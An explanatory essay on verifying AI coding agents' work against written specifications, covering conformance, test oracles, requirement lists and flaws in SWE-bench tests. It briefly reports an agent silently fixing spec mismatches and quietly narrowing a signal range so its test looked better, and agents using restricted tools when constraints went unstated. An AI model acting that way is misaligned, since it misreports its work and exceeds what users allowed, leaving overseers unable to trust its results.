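# Checking AI-produced work against a written specification, and defining drift from it

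## What it means for work to match a specification

A specification, or spec, is a written statement of what a piece of work must do or be. Most specifications are in ordinary language. Each demand in a specification is a requirement, which the finished work either meets or fails. The work conforms to its specification when it meets every requirement. Builders, translators and programmers have long worked from specifications written by other people.

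The reader of a specification is now often an AI system, such as a language model that returns text or a coding agent, which is a language model that can also open files, run commands and edit a program. In spec-driven development, programmers write the specification first, often as a Markdown file (plain text with a few formatting marks) kept beside the code, and an agent writes the program from it. The agent can produce code faster than anyone can read it carefully. Garg (2026), in *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off*, argues that the bottleneck in AI-assisted programming has moved from generating code to verifying it. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, describe tasks that contain many requirements and take hundreds of lines of code across several files.

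Two invented specifications will serve as examples. In the first, an online shop wants an export function from a coding agent:

> Write a function that exports the last 30 days' orders as a CSV file. Leave out cancelled orders and sort by date. It should be fast. Don't change anything else.

(CSV, for comma-separated values, is a plain-text format for tables.) In the second, a hospital wants a summary from a language model:

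> Summarise this trial report for lay readers in under 150 words. Name every risk.

### Many right answers

Neither text describes one right output. The export function could fetch its rows with a database query or with a loop, and it could put the newest orders first or the oldest. The shop never mentioned columns, so any sensible choice of columns will do. A specification that leaves open a choice which the output has to make is underspecified, and in practice nearly all of them are. (Ambiguity, where one phrase has two readings, is a separate trouble.)

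It helps to write this down. Let R₁, …, Rₙ be the requirements, each of them true or false of an output *o*. The specification then describes a set of permitted outputs:

C = { *o* : R₁(*o*) and R₂(*o*) and … and Rₙ(*o*) }

An output conforms when it belongs to C, the set of outputs that meet every requirement. A difference between an agent's program and a model answer doesn't by itself show that the program fails to conform, because both may belong to C. Adding a requirement can never enlarge C, and it may leave C empty. Suppose a specification asks for a summary of a trial report that is under 150 words, names every risk, and is clear to a lay reader. If the report lists seventty risks, there may be no such summary, in which case no output can conform, however good the model.

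Members of C need not be equally good. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) specifies the control software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The machine has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier once visitors have used up all the coins. One machine might lock at once, while another might wait, within the limit, in case another coin makes locking unnecessary. Both conform, but Jackson and Zave prefer the second because it makes the turnstile run more smoothly. Conformance is a yes-or-no relation between an output and a text, so anyone who wants the better of two conforming outputs has to ask for it or choose it afterwards.

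### Conformance under assumptions

The 760-millisecond figure comes from the turnstile's hydraulics, and how Jackson and Zave derive it is the most useful part of their paper.

The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, and it wants anyone who has paid to be able to enter. The first requirement means that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins, or Enter ≤ Coin. The software cannot enforce this directly, because it can only lock and unlock the barrier and cannot make people pay. It receives a signal when a coin drops and when someone pushes the barrier, but not when a visitor gets through.

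Jackson and Zave define "requirement" and "specification" more narrowly than most people do. A requirement is a wish about the world outside the machine. A specification describes only what the machine does at its boundary with that world. It refers only to things the machine has access to, constrains only what the machine controls, and never depends on the future. The specs that people give to AI systems mix the two. For example, "sort by date" describes the output, while "for lay readers" is about whether people will understand it.

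Getting from the zoo's wish to instructions for a machine takes facts about turnstiles:

1. Pushes and entries alternate, and a push comes first. Entries can therefore never outnumber pushes.
2. It follows that if the machine keeps Push ≤ Coin, then Enter ≤ Coin holds as well.
3. Nobody can push a locked barrier, at least as long as the unlock and lock signals alternate. (What the mechanism does otherwise is unknown.) So the machine must alternate them, and must lock when pushes have caught up with coins.
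4. Hydraulic damping puts at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more pass before the next push. The machine has 760 milliseconds to lock.

With S for the specification, E for the facts about the environment and R for the customer's requirement, the whole argument has the form

S, E ⊢ R

which reads: from S and E together, R follows. Requirements engineers call this a satisfaction argument. The general framework behind it appeared in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which Zave, in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering*, credits with making it possible to say exactly when requirements engineering is complete. The premises must also be consistent with one another, a condition that van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, includes when he sets out the argument. This matters more than it may seem to, since anything at all follows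 from premises that contradict each other.

The conclusion doesn't follow without E. If the damper wears out and the next visitor can push after 500 milliseconds, the software still does everything in its specification, but people get in without paying. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) gives a less mechanical example, a security system that unlocks a door for anyone who types a valid password. The same program may work well in an office, where staff keep their passwords to themselves, and fail completely in a care home where residents share theirs because they cannot remember them.

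Work can also break its specification and still meet the requirement behind it. If the turnstile locks too late, a visitor can push without paying, then drop in a coin before the barrier comes round. The machine has then broken its specification, but the zoo has lost nothing. Jackson and Zave had to make the specification stricter than the zoo's requirement because no machine can ensure that a visitor who has already pushed will pay.

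Wrong assumptions are easy to miss because the reasoning built on them can be valid. Van Lamsweerde's example is an automatic handbrake that should release when the driver wants to set off. The controller releases it when the engine speeds up, assuming that this happens only when someone presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioning also speeds up the engine. Van Lamsweerde also mentions a serious incident in which an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in the rain. It may have resulted from the assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway, which is false when the tyres aquaplane.

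The shop's export function has the same structure. An agent would probably leave out cancelled orders by dropping every row whose status field is "cancelled". That works if staff record every cancellation in that field. If they cancel telephone orders by entering a refund instead, the file will include orders that the shop regards as cancelled. Whether the function conforms depends on whether the agent may assume that the status field captures every cancellation, and the specification does not settle that.

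Wang and Zhang build this dependence into their definition, in which an implementation choice meets a requirement *under* a set of premises. The premises may come from the task description or from the agent, including conclusions that the task never stated. In one of their cases, the task asked for a method that repairs a partly converted record, "fixing failed fields with new data while preserving structured fields". The agent considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, but chose a design that could overwrite the good ones because it took "preserving" a field to mean only that the field would still be there. The code met the requirement under that premise but not under the task description as Wang and Zhang read it, and it failed two of the 69 evaluation tests. The stricter reading is surely the natural one here, but deciding that a premise does not follow from a text still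 takes interpretation, and other phrases will be less clear. A verdict of "conforms" is therefore incomplete until someone states the assumptions behind it.

### The oracle problem

Even with the assumptions fixed, something has to decide whether the work matches the specification. Software testers call this an oracle, and it can be a test, a proof, a person, or a language model acting as a judge. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour, and the oracle problem as the difficulty of telling the two apart for a given input. Generating inputs is comparatively easy to automate, but knowing the correct output is much harder. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, a human has to judge the output, and may know expectations and norms that nobody wrote down.

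Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. They class 317 of these as work on oracles that check a system against a formal specification, but they also remark that practitioners do not often write specifications. In spec-driven development the specification does exist, but it is written in prose, which cannot be executed.

In the two examples of ordinary specifications, how much a program can decide varies a good deal from one demand to the next.

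| Demand | What a program can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Last 30 days' orders | Whether each row falls inside the period | Which time zone, and whether today counts |
| CSV file | Whether the file parses | Very little |
| Leave out cancelled orders | Whether any row has the status "cancelled" | Whether that status covers every cancellation |
| Sort by date | Whether the rows are in order | Which date: order, payment or dispatch |
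| Fast | The running time on a given machine and data set | How fast is fast enough |
| Change nothing else | Which lines differ from before | Which of those changes the export needed |
| Under 150 words | The word count | Very little |
| Name every risk | Whether a listed term appears | What the risks are, and whether a paraphrase names one |
| For lay readers | Sentence length, rare words | Whether a lay reader would understand it |

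Some of the judgements in the right-hand column take more work than others. Someone can define "fast" once, say as two seconds for 100,000 orders, and a program can apply that figure from then on. The time zone can also be settled once. But each new summary needs its own judgement about whether a lay reader would understand it, and each changed line needs one about whether it was part of the job.

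### Two kinds of error

To say how an oracle can go wrong, Barr and colleagues imagine a perfect one, the ground truth G, which always gives the right answer. Nobody has access to G except in the most trivial cases, but it makes the definitions exact. A real oracle D is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct:

soundness: D(*a*) ⇒ G(*a*)
completeness: G(*a*) ⇒ D(*a*)

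An unsound oracle can make false acceptances, passing work that does not conform to the specification, and an incomplete one can make false rejections, failing work that does conform. Either soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone, because an oracle that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Barr and colleagues say that test oracles cannot in general be both. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, concludes that oracles are heuristics, which help people decide but sometimes point them to the wrong decision.

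Some oracles return a probability instead of a verdict. If such an oracle is right more often than not about a particular piece of work, asking it many times and taking the majority answer can bring the result as close to certainty as needed. But this condition must hold for each piece of work separately. An oracle that misreads "every risk" as "every serious risk" will probably do so every time, and repetition will then only make its answer look more certain.

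The two errors do different amounts of harm, mainly because of what happens next. After a false rejection, somebody checks the export function again, finds nothing wrong, and has lost half an hour. After a false acceptance, nobody checks again, so the fault surfaces later and somewhere else. It may turn up in the shop's accounts, where cancelled orders have counted as revenue, or with a patient who joined a trial without being told of a risk. False rejections also do harm more slowly. People who see too many false alarms stop reading them, and an agent told to repair correct code may well break it.

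The balance between the two is simple to calculate. Suppose a checker puts the probability that a piece of work conforms at *p*, a false acceptance costs *a* and a false rejection costs *r*. Accepting the work has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of *pr*. Accepting is the cheaper course when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*)

If a false acceptance is as bad as a false rejection, the checker can accept work that is more likely than not to match the specification. If a false acceptance is twenty times worse, which seems a modest estimate for a missing risk in the hospital's summary, the checker needs to be more than 95 per cent sure. Whether an oracle is good enough therefore depends on the specification it is checking against.

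This gets harder as the specification gets longer. Conforming work must meet every requirement, so an oracle that checks them one at a time could wrongly reject it at any check. Suppose each check on the export function's six requirements wrongly fails good work 2 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Then 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11 per cent, of good export functions will fail at least one check. With fifty requirements, the figure is about 64 per cent. Making each check more lenient lowers it, but an export function that breaks only one requirement will then pass if the check for that requirement is too lenient.

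## Getting checkable requirements out of a written specification

Someone has to turn the shop's four sentences into requirements R₁, …, Rₙ that an oracle can decide one at a time.

Splitting the sentences phrase by phrase gives six items: every row falls within the last 30 days, the file parses as CSV, no row is a cancelled order, the rows are in date order, the export is fast, and nothing else has changed. A function that writes an empty file passes all six. The shop wants its orders in the file, so "exports the last 30 days' orders" contains two requirements, that the file includes nothing older and leaves out nothing recent.

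The requirement "every order from the last 30 days appears" cannot stand alone, because it contradicts "no cancelled order appears" as soon as a customer cancels a recent order. In the shop's specification, the later sentence qualifies the earlier one, so they don't conflict. Once they are separate items, the exception has to be written into the first item.

| Item | Words it comes from | Force |
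|---|---|---|
| The file parses as CSV | "as a CSV file" | MUST |
| Every uncancelled order from the last 30 days appears | "exports the last 30 days' orders"; "Leave out cancelled orders" | MUST |
| No older order appears | "the last 30 days' orders" | MUST |
| No cancelled order appears | "Leave out cancelled orders" | MUST |
| The rows are in date order | "sort by date" | MUST |
| 100,000 orders take under two seconds | "It should be fast" | SHOULD |
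| Nothing changes except what the export needs | "Don't change anything else" | MUST |

The words in the last column come from internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement. SHOULD means someone may have valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but must first understand and weigh the full implications. MAY means an item is optional. The shop's lower-case "should" is everyday English and could easily have meant "must", so somebody ought to ask.

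A SHOULD item fits poorly with a definition in which every requirement is true or false of an output. A slow export may still be acceptable if the agent had a good reason, so the checker needs to see the reason as well as the running time. A MAY item rules out nothing, but it records that the shop left a choice open on purpose. Bradner advises writers to use the imperatives sparingly and never to impose a method that interoperability doesn't require. The same advice suits the shop, since "you MUST use a database query" would exclude a loop that works just as well.

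The middle column lets anyone compare the list with the text and see that the shop never wrote the two-second limit. An export that takes three seconds would therefore fail a limit that the checker chose.

On larger jobs, the source text is spread over several documents. In *OctoBench*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew up 7,098 yes-or-no items for 217 coding tasks, about 33 per task, from users' requests, system prompts, project policy files and tool descriptions. They ran a reference agent 16 times on each task, had a model propose items from the record of each run, merged the lists, and had people and models review the result. They needed the runs because some instructions apply only once an agent takes a particular action. The list could still omit an instruction that none of the 16 runs triggered.

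### What the list leaves out

The shop surely expects each order to appear only once and the file to contain no card numbers, but neither expectation can be linked to a sentence in the specification. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet expectations that the prompt leaves out in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, then wrote prompts that stated only half of those for each task. In 41.1 per cent of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. The figure was 70.7 per cent for requirements about format, but only 22.9 per cent for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather.

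These guesses were also less stable across model updates. When Yang, Shi and colleagues moved to a newer version of the same model, compliance fell by more than 20 per cent for 5.9 per cent of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably guess better, but a developer still can't tell from the prompt which guesses will hold after the next update.

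"Don't change anything else" is the hardest sentence to break into checkable items. The other items describe the export, but checking this one means comparing the shop's whole program before and after the change. What counts as "else" also depends on the other items. For example, a new database index might be allowed because the export has to be fast. The shop could ask for separate checks that prices, invoices and logins still work, but it could never list everything that should stay the same.

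However, leaving the sentence out is risky. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its context and manage its tools). With full instructions, agents completed the task in 77.0 per cent of runs and kept to the constraints in 98.7 per cent. When the instructions omitted constraints, such as which data the agent could access or what it had to preserve, agents completed the task in 77.5 per cent of runs, but no run both completed the task and kept to the constraints.

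That zero is partly due to the design, because every task offered restricted tools alongside the proper ones. The agents also broke no rules in the text they received. Huang and colleagues judged them by rules that appeared only in the full version, so the result measures how far the work was from what the user wanted, not whether it conformed to the text the agents were given.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and silence

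"Sort by date" is ambiguous because it could mean the order date or the payment date, both of which are precise. "Fast" is vague because no sharp boundary separates half a second, which is fast, from ten minutes, which isn't. The specification doesn't define which columns to include.

Ambiguity, vagueness and silence affect C, the set of conforming outputs, in different ways. An ambiguous text describes two sets, and an export may belong to only one of them. A vague text describes one set but leaves it unclear whether borderline exports belong to it. A text that is silent on a point still describes a definite set, though it may be larger than the shop would like. The shop can fix the ambiguity by picking a date and the vagueness by picking a number. It can fix the silence by listing the columns or by saying that any sensible choice will do.

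Researchers often use these words differently. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, call a requirement ambiguous for code generation when it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, whose programs should give different outputs for at least one input:

F_I(*x*) ≠ F_I′(*x*) for some *x*

For instance, "remove duplicate occurrences" could turn the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 into 1, 3, 5 or into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Their category of "vagueness", however, covers omitted details, which is silence in the sense used here. In one case, they removed the restriction to odd digits and asked only for "the product of the digits". For 3526, the product is 180 with all the digits and 15 with only the odd ones.

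Few readers would think of odd digits unprompted. A program that returns 180 follows the text but fails tests written for the original task. Across the benchmark, ambiguous wording lowered the share of first attempts that passed all the tests by an average of 7.2 percentage points, but some of those failures must have come from programs that followed the text exactly.

### One specification, two agents

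Inguglia (2026), in *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, gave nearly identical written specifications to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to add 100 simulated signals from merging black holes to simulated detector noise, then find them by comparing the data with a bank of template signals. A signal counted as detected if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was above 8.

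The specification had three mismatches with the system the agents were working on. It called for a command-line option that the installed software lacked, and it numbered the signal files from 1 to 100 when they ran from 0 to 99. The third mismatch involved the header of a data file. Claude Code corrected all three without reporting them and finished in 3.4 minutes. Codex reported each one, patched the script, restarted the affected stage and finished in 15.9 minutes. Both agents found all 100 signals, so a reader couldn't tell from the results alone that the specification needed correcting.

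Both agents also missed the success criterion of fewer than 1,000 templates, each building about 3,400. Inguglia attributes this to another item in the specification, the lower frequency limit of 5 Hz, which makes the signals longer and so requires more templates. Each item looks reasonable on its own, but apparently no agent could satisfy both. It is also unclear whether the template limit was a firm requirement, since Inguglia lists it as a success criterion and later calls it an estimate.

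In a second run, the agents had to rescale the signals to "SNR in [7, 50]". Codex used that range and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97, below the detection threshold of 8. Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8 and found all 100 signals. Neither agent mentioned making a choice.

Inguglia treats this as two interpretations of an ambiguous instruction, which seems generous to Claude Code. The phrase "in [7, 50]" has one ordinary reading, and Inguglia agrees that Codex followed it more faithfully. The instruction didn't specify whether signals below the threshold belonged in the test at all. Claude Code left them out, which made the test easier and gave it the better-looking score. Inguglia recommends stating such boundaries as hard constraints and requiring agents to report every deviation. The comparison is poor evidence about which agent is more reliable in general, because it covers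 one simple pipeline, run twice, and the agents' behaviour was reconstructed partly from their own records.

### The two-implementation test

Comparing two builders' work can also be a deliberate test of a specification. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) suggests giving a specification to two engineers, or two independent language models, and checking whether the results agree in their visible behaviour. If they differ, the specification is ambiguous and needs fixing. The idea comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams build the same program so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one.

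The shop would run both exports on the same orders and compare the files. The test data would need an order placed on Monday and paid for on Thursday, with another order in between, because otherwise the two readings of "date" would give the same file. If the rows are sorted differently, the shop knows that it must say which date it means. If the columns differ, it may not need to do anything, because Monperrus advises treating behaviour that a specification doesn't describe as intentionally undefined.

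A difference can also come from an ordinary bug. Yang, Hu and colleagues measured how often two programs written for the same requirement gave different test results. On one set of tasks, with programs from five models, 57.3 per cent of pairs conflicted when the requirement was ambiguous and 51.0 per cent when it was clear. If half of a team's requirements are ambiguous, one conflicting pair raises the probability that its requirement is ambiguous only from 50 to about 53 per cent.

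Comparing several programs from the same model gave a stronger signal. On an easier set of tasks, the rate of conflict between GPT-4's programs rose from 14.1 to 28.3 per cent, which would raise the probability from 50 to about 67 per cent. These models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models make fewer plain mistakes, so a larger share of their conflicts should come from a real problem in the text.

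The test also can't detect a misreading that both builders share. In one example from *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 wrote 20 programs to remove repeated edges from a graph. All 20 behaved identically and were wrong, even though the requirement came with an example that made the intended reading clear. Samples from one model are hardly independent, but two different models can share a mistake too. For example, both might drop every order with the status "cancelled" but keep the telephone cancellations that staff had entered as refunds, and their outputs would match. Comparing the two CSV files also doesn't show what else each agent changed in the shop's program.

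A variant of the test doesn't require anyone to build anything. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translated each of 64 requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times, and a solver found disagreements between the translations for 12 requirements. One cause was that two ranges, "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", both included 200. After automatic rewording, all the translations agreed. That is good evidence that the model now interprets each requirement consistently, but it doesn't show that its interpretation is what the engineers meant.

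### Asking instead of guessing

An agent that notices a gap could ask about it, but agents often don't. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 software issues (bug reports and feature requests) and gave the full versions to a simulated user who could answer the agents' questions. The agents did not ask unless the prompt told them to. When the prompt required them to ask, performance improved by up to 74 per cent over working from the short version alone.

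Later models vary widely in how often they ask for clarification. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a way to question the user and ran each 100 times on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent, and Gemini 3 Flash never. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the work. By then an agent may have done a good deal of work based on its first guess.

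Asking about everything wouldn't help much either. When Yang, Hu and colleagues asked models whether requirements were ambiguous, Claude 3.5 caught nearly all the ambiguous ones, but about half of its warnings were about clear ones. It does seem possible to choose questions better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask clarifying questions. The model matched GPT-5's results on software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1, by focusing on what mattered to the task and what the user could answer.

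Agents are worst at asking about missing prohibitions. Huang and colleagues estimated how success rates would change if every agent that asked a question then performed as well as it did with full instructions. The rate would rise from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2 per cent when the constraints were missing. An agent can't make much progress without a goal, but nothing about writing an export function would prompt it to ask whether the invoices are off limits.

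### The arithmetic of combining items

Writing everything down would close many of these gaps, but a longer list is harder to satisfy in full. If an output meets each of *n* items with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets them all with probability *pⁿ*. With 20 items at 95 per cent each, about 36 per cent of outputs would meet the whole list. For 90 per cent of outputs to meet all 20, each item would need a success rate of about 99.5 per cent.

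False rejections also add up, as they did with the six checks on the export function. With 20 items, a judge that wrongly fails 3 per cent of good items will reject about 46 per cent of fully conforming outputs. If each item is good 95 per cent of the time and the judge never passes a bad one, (0.95 × 0.97)²⁰, or about 20 per cent, of outputs will pass, although 36 per cent conform. If the judge instead passes one bad item in five, about 24 per cent will pass, and roughly a fifth of those will break at least one requirement.

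The share of outputs that meet every item depends heavily on whether failures are independent. If the same 5 per cent of outputs failed every item, 95 per cent would conform. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 14 models up to 12 constraints on a piece of text and found that failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.017. When models had to select objects from generated scenes, the correlation was 0.89, because a model that misperceived the scene got several constraints wrong together. Failures in coding could follow either pattern. An agent that reads from the wrong database table, for example, will probably fail several of the shop's items at once.

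The value of *p* also varies. Yang, Shi and colleagues found that performance could fall by 19 per cent as prompts stated more requirements, so stating a requirement that the model would have met anyway may do harm. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the best model followed 68 per cent of 500 instructions to include particular keywords. Some requirements are also much harder than others. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always included a title when asked but met a demand for a specific character count only 62 per cent of the time. A model can't meet every requirement on a list more often than it meets the hardest one.

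Ding and colleagues reported an averaged score, the share of items that an agent met, and an all-or-nothing score, the share of tasks on which it met every item. Across eight models, the averaged scores ran from 80 to 86 per cent and the all-or-nothing scores from 10 to 28 per cent. If a task had 33 items and an agent had an independent 86 per cent chance of meeting each one, it would meet them all less than one time in a hundred, so the failures must have clustered in some tasks. Part of the gap between the scores may come from the judges. Changing the judge model moved Claude Opus 4.5's averaged score by about two points and its all-or-nothing score by more than five.

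Only the all-or-nothing score matches the definition of conformance. An export whose only fault is that it includes cancelled orders meets six of the seven items in the table, or 86 per cent, even though it will put false revenue in the accounts. The averaged score also depends on how finely someone split the text. If the checker replaces "the file parses as CSV" with separate items for the header, the separators and the quotation marks, the same export scores eight out of nine, or 89 per cent. Weighting the items, as in a rubric, can reduce this effect, but someone has to choose the weights.

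Averages are still useful for finding which kinds of item an agent tends to break. Splitting an item doesn't change a correct all-or-nothing verdict, but each extra check could wrongly reject the work. The SHOULD items are best reported separately, because otherwise an export that is slow for a good reason would fail.

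## Testing code against the specification

A test turns a requirement into an input and an expected result. To test the export function, a programmer fills a small database with invented orders, fixes the date, runs the function, and compares the file it writes with the file it should have written. Suppose the test sets the date to 31 March 2026 and uses four orders:

| Order | Placed and paid | Status | Should it appear? |
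|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 March | complete | Yes |
| 102 | 12 March | cancelled | No |
| 103 | 20 March | complete | Yes |
| 104 | 10 February | complete | No, too old |

The expected file has a header and two rows:

```
order,date,total
101,2026-03-05,40.00
103,2026-03-20,15.50
```

The test passes only if the two files are identical. It would catch an export that included the cancelled order or the one from February, and repeating it automatically after every change takes almost no work.

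The test would also miss many problems. Customers paid for every order on the day they placed it, and nobody cancelled by telephone, so the test doesn't cover later payments or telephone cancellations. Four orders are too few to show whether the export is fast, and the file doesn't show whether the agent also changed the invoices. A function that ignored the database and always wrote these three lines would pass.

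But the same test is stricter than the shop's four-sentence specification. It fails an export that puts the newest order first, names the second column "order_date" or adds the customer's name, though the specification allows all three. If the test calls `export_orders`, it will fail a function with any other name before checking any rows.

Both faults are easy to see in symbols. Write *o*(*x*) for what a program *o* does with an input *x*. A suite of *m* tests pairs each input *x*ᵢ with a set *E*ᵢ of acceptable results, so the programs that pass form the set

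A = { *o* : *o*(*x*₁) ∈ *E*₁ and … and *o*(*x*ₘ) ∈ *E*ₘ }

False acceptances are programs in A but not in C, the set of conforming programs, and false rejections are programs in C but not in A. Adding a test can only shrink A, so it may remove false acceptances but can never remove a false rejection. To do that, somebody has to enlarge an *E*ᵢ, for example by accepting the columns in any order, or delete the test. Either change may cause a nonconforming program to be accepted.

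### Faulty patches that pass

Much of the evidence on how often tests go wrong comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The patch is then run against tests that the agent does not see, taken from the pull request in which the project's developers submitted their own fix. Some of these tests fail before the developers' fix and pass after it. Others pass both before and after, and check that the patch has not broken the rest of the program. The issue therefore serves as the specification, and the oracle is a set of tests written by people who had one particular fix in mind.

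In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a filtered version of SWE-bench. It contains the 500 problems that remained after three engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined all 877 patches with which three tools had passed these tasks, looking for faults that the tests had missed.

Wang and colleagues first ran all the existing tests, because the benchmark ran only the test files that the developers had modified in their pull request. On average, 7.8 per cent of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed a test that the developers' own patch passed. These patches had broken something elsewhere in the program, which the shop's "Don't change anything else" is meant to prevent.

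They built a tool called PatchDiff to find faults that no developer had written a test for. It gives a language model the generated patch, the developers' patch and the relevant code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. PatchDiff runs each candidate test 20 times with each patch, and keeps it only if it passes every time with one and fails at least once with the other. This is the two-implementation test, but the project has already accepted one of the implementations. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6 per cent of the passing patches.

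One generated patch was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It was meant to fix an issue where creating a point with evaluation switched off caused an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were ordinary integers. The developers corrected the check that raised the error. The generated patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off, which removed the false error but also let through coordinates that were actually imaginary, a case the benchmark's tests didn't cover.

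A generated patch that differs from the developers' patch isn't necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the behavior on which the patches differed. In one case, users of the plotting library Matplotlib couldn't save a figure to a file. The generated patch fixed this, but the reloaded figure had no canvas, the object it is drawn on. The developers' patch kept the canvas available, but the issue didn't specify whether it should be kept.

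Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 met the request but damaged something else, and six fixed the problem only for some inputs. Three contained irrelevant changes that caused faults, and two had plain coding errors. Among all 77 patches, the difference came from something extra in the generated patch in 27.3 per cent of cases and from something missing in only 5.2 per cent.

From these figures, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 per cent of passing patches are incorrect, which would inflate the tools' scores by 6.4 percentage points. They scale 22 out of 77 up to all the patches that differed, then add 23 that only the developers' other tests had caught. They count none of the undecided patches as incorrect. If all of them were, the share would be about 31 per cent. The true share is probably well between these two figures, but more testing can't narrow the range much, because someone would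 have to decide what each issue required. PatchDiff relied on a small model from 2024, and the patches in which it found no difference may also contain faults.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of the opposite error, in which tests reject correct code. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent of these problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required implementation details that the description left open, and in 18.8 per cent, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. A further 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

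One problem was to show Python's type hints in the diagrams drawn by Pylint, a tool that analyses code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote but which isn't mentioned in the issue. A patch that draws the diagrams correctly but has no function of that name fails at the import. Another problem came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The benchmark used the text of only one issue but kept the tests for all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

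The 59.4 per cent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model had trouble with, and impossible tests are one cause of trouble. The 82 flawed problems are about 16 per cent of the full 500, even though three people had checked every problem for this kind of flaw. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the organisation's earlier estimate of the error rate, which was much lower at 5 to 10 per cent.

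Tests like these also favour models that have seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the specification didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a remark that the parameter might have been added in about version 4.1 of Django, the web framework involved. An agent working only from the specification would have had little chance of choosing that name.

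OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, whose makers had tried to avoid loose descriptions. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, human experts turned the original issues into a problem statement and a list of requirements, sometimes including the names the tests would use, and people checked the tests for relevance. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

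In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4 per cent of all the tasks). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1 per cent).

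As before, some tests were too strict, and some descriptions omitted something the tests enforced. OpenAI also found descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests, and tests that covered so little that incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, but the agent-led review did so in only 4.1 per cent. A missing test seems to be harder to notice than a test that requires something odd.

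These figures also cast some doubt on the 80.3 per cent score. If 27.4 per cent of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score only 72.6 per cent, so a model that scored 80.3 per cent must have passed more than a quarter of the broken ones. Low coverage could explain only some of those passes on either count. For the rest, the model must have guessed, inferred or remembered something that the description left out or got wrong.

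A company that sells coding models has an interest in blaming the tests, but outsiders can check the examples, and at least one reached a similar conclusion. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. A lower figure than the company's makes sense, because a task whose tests accept incomplete work is broken but still solvable.

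### Changing the text or changing the tests

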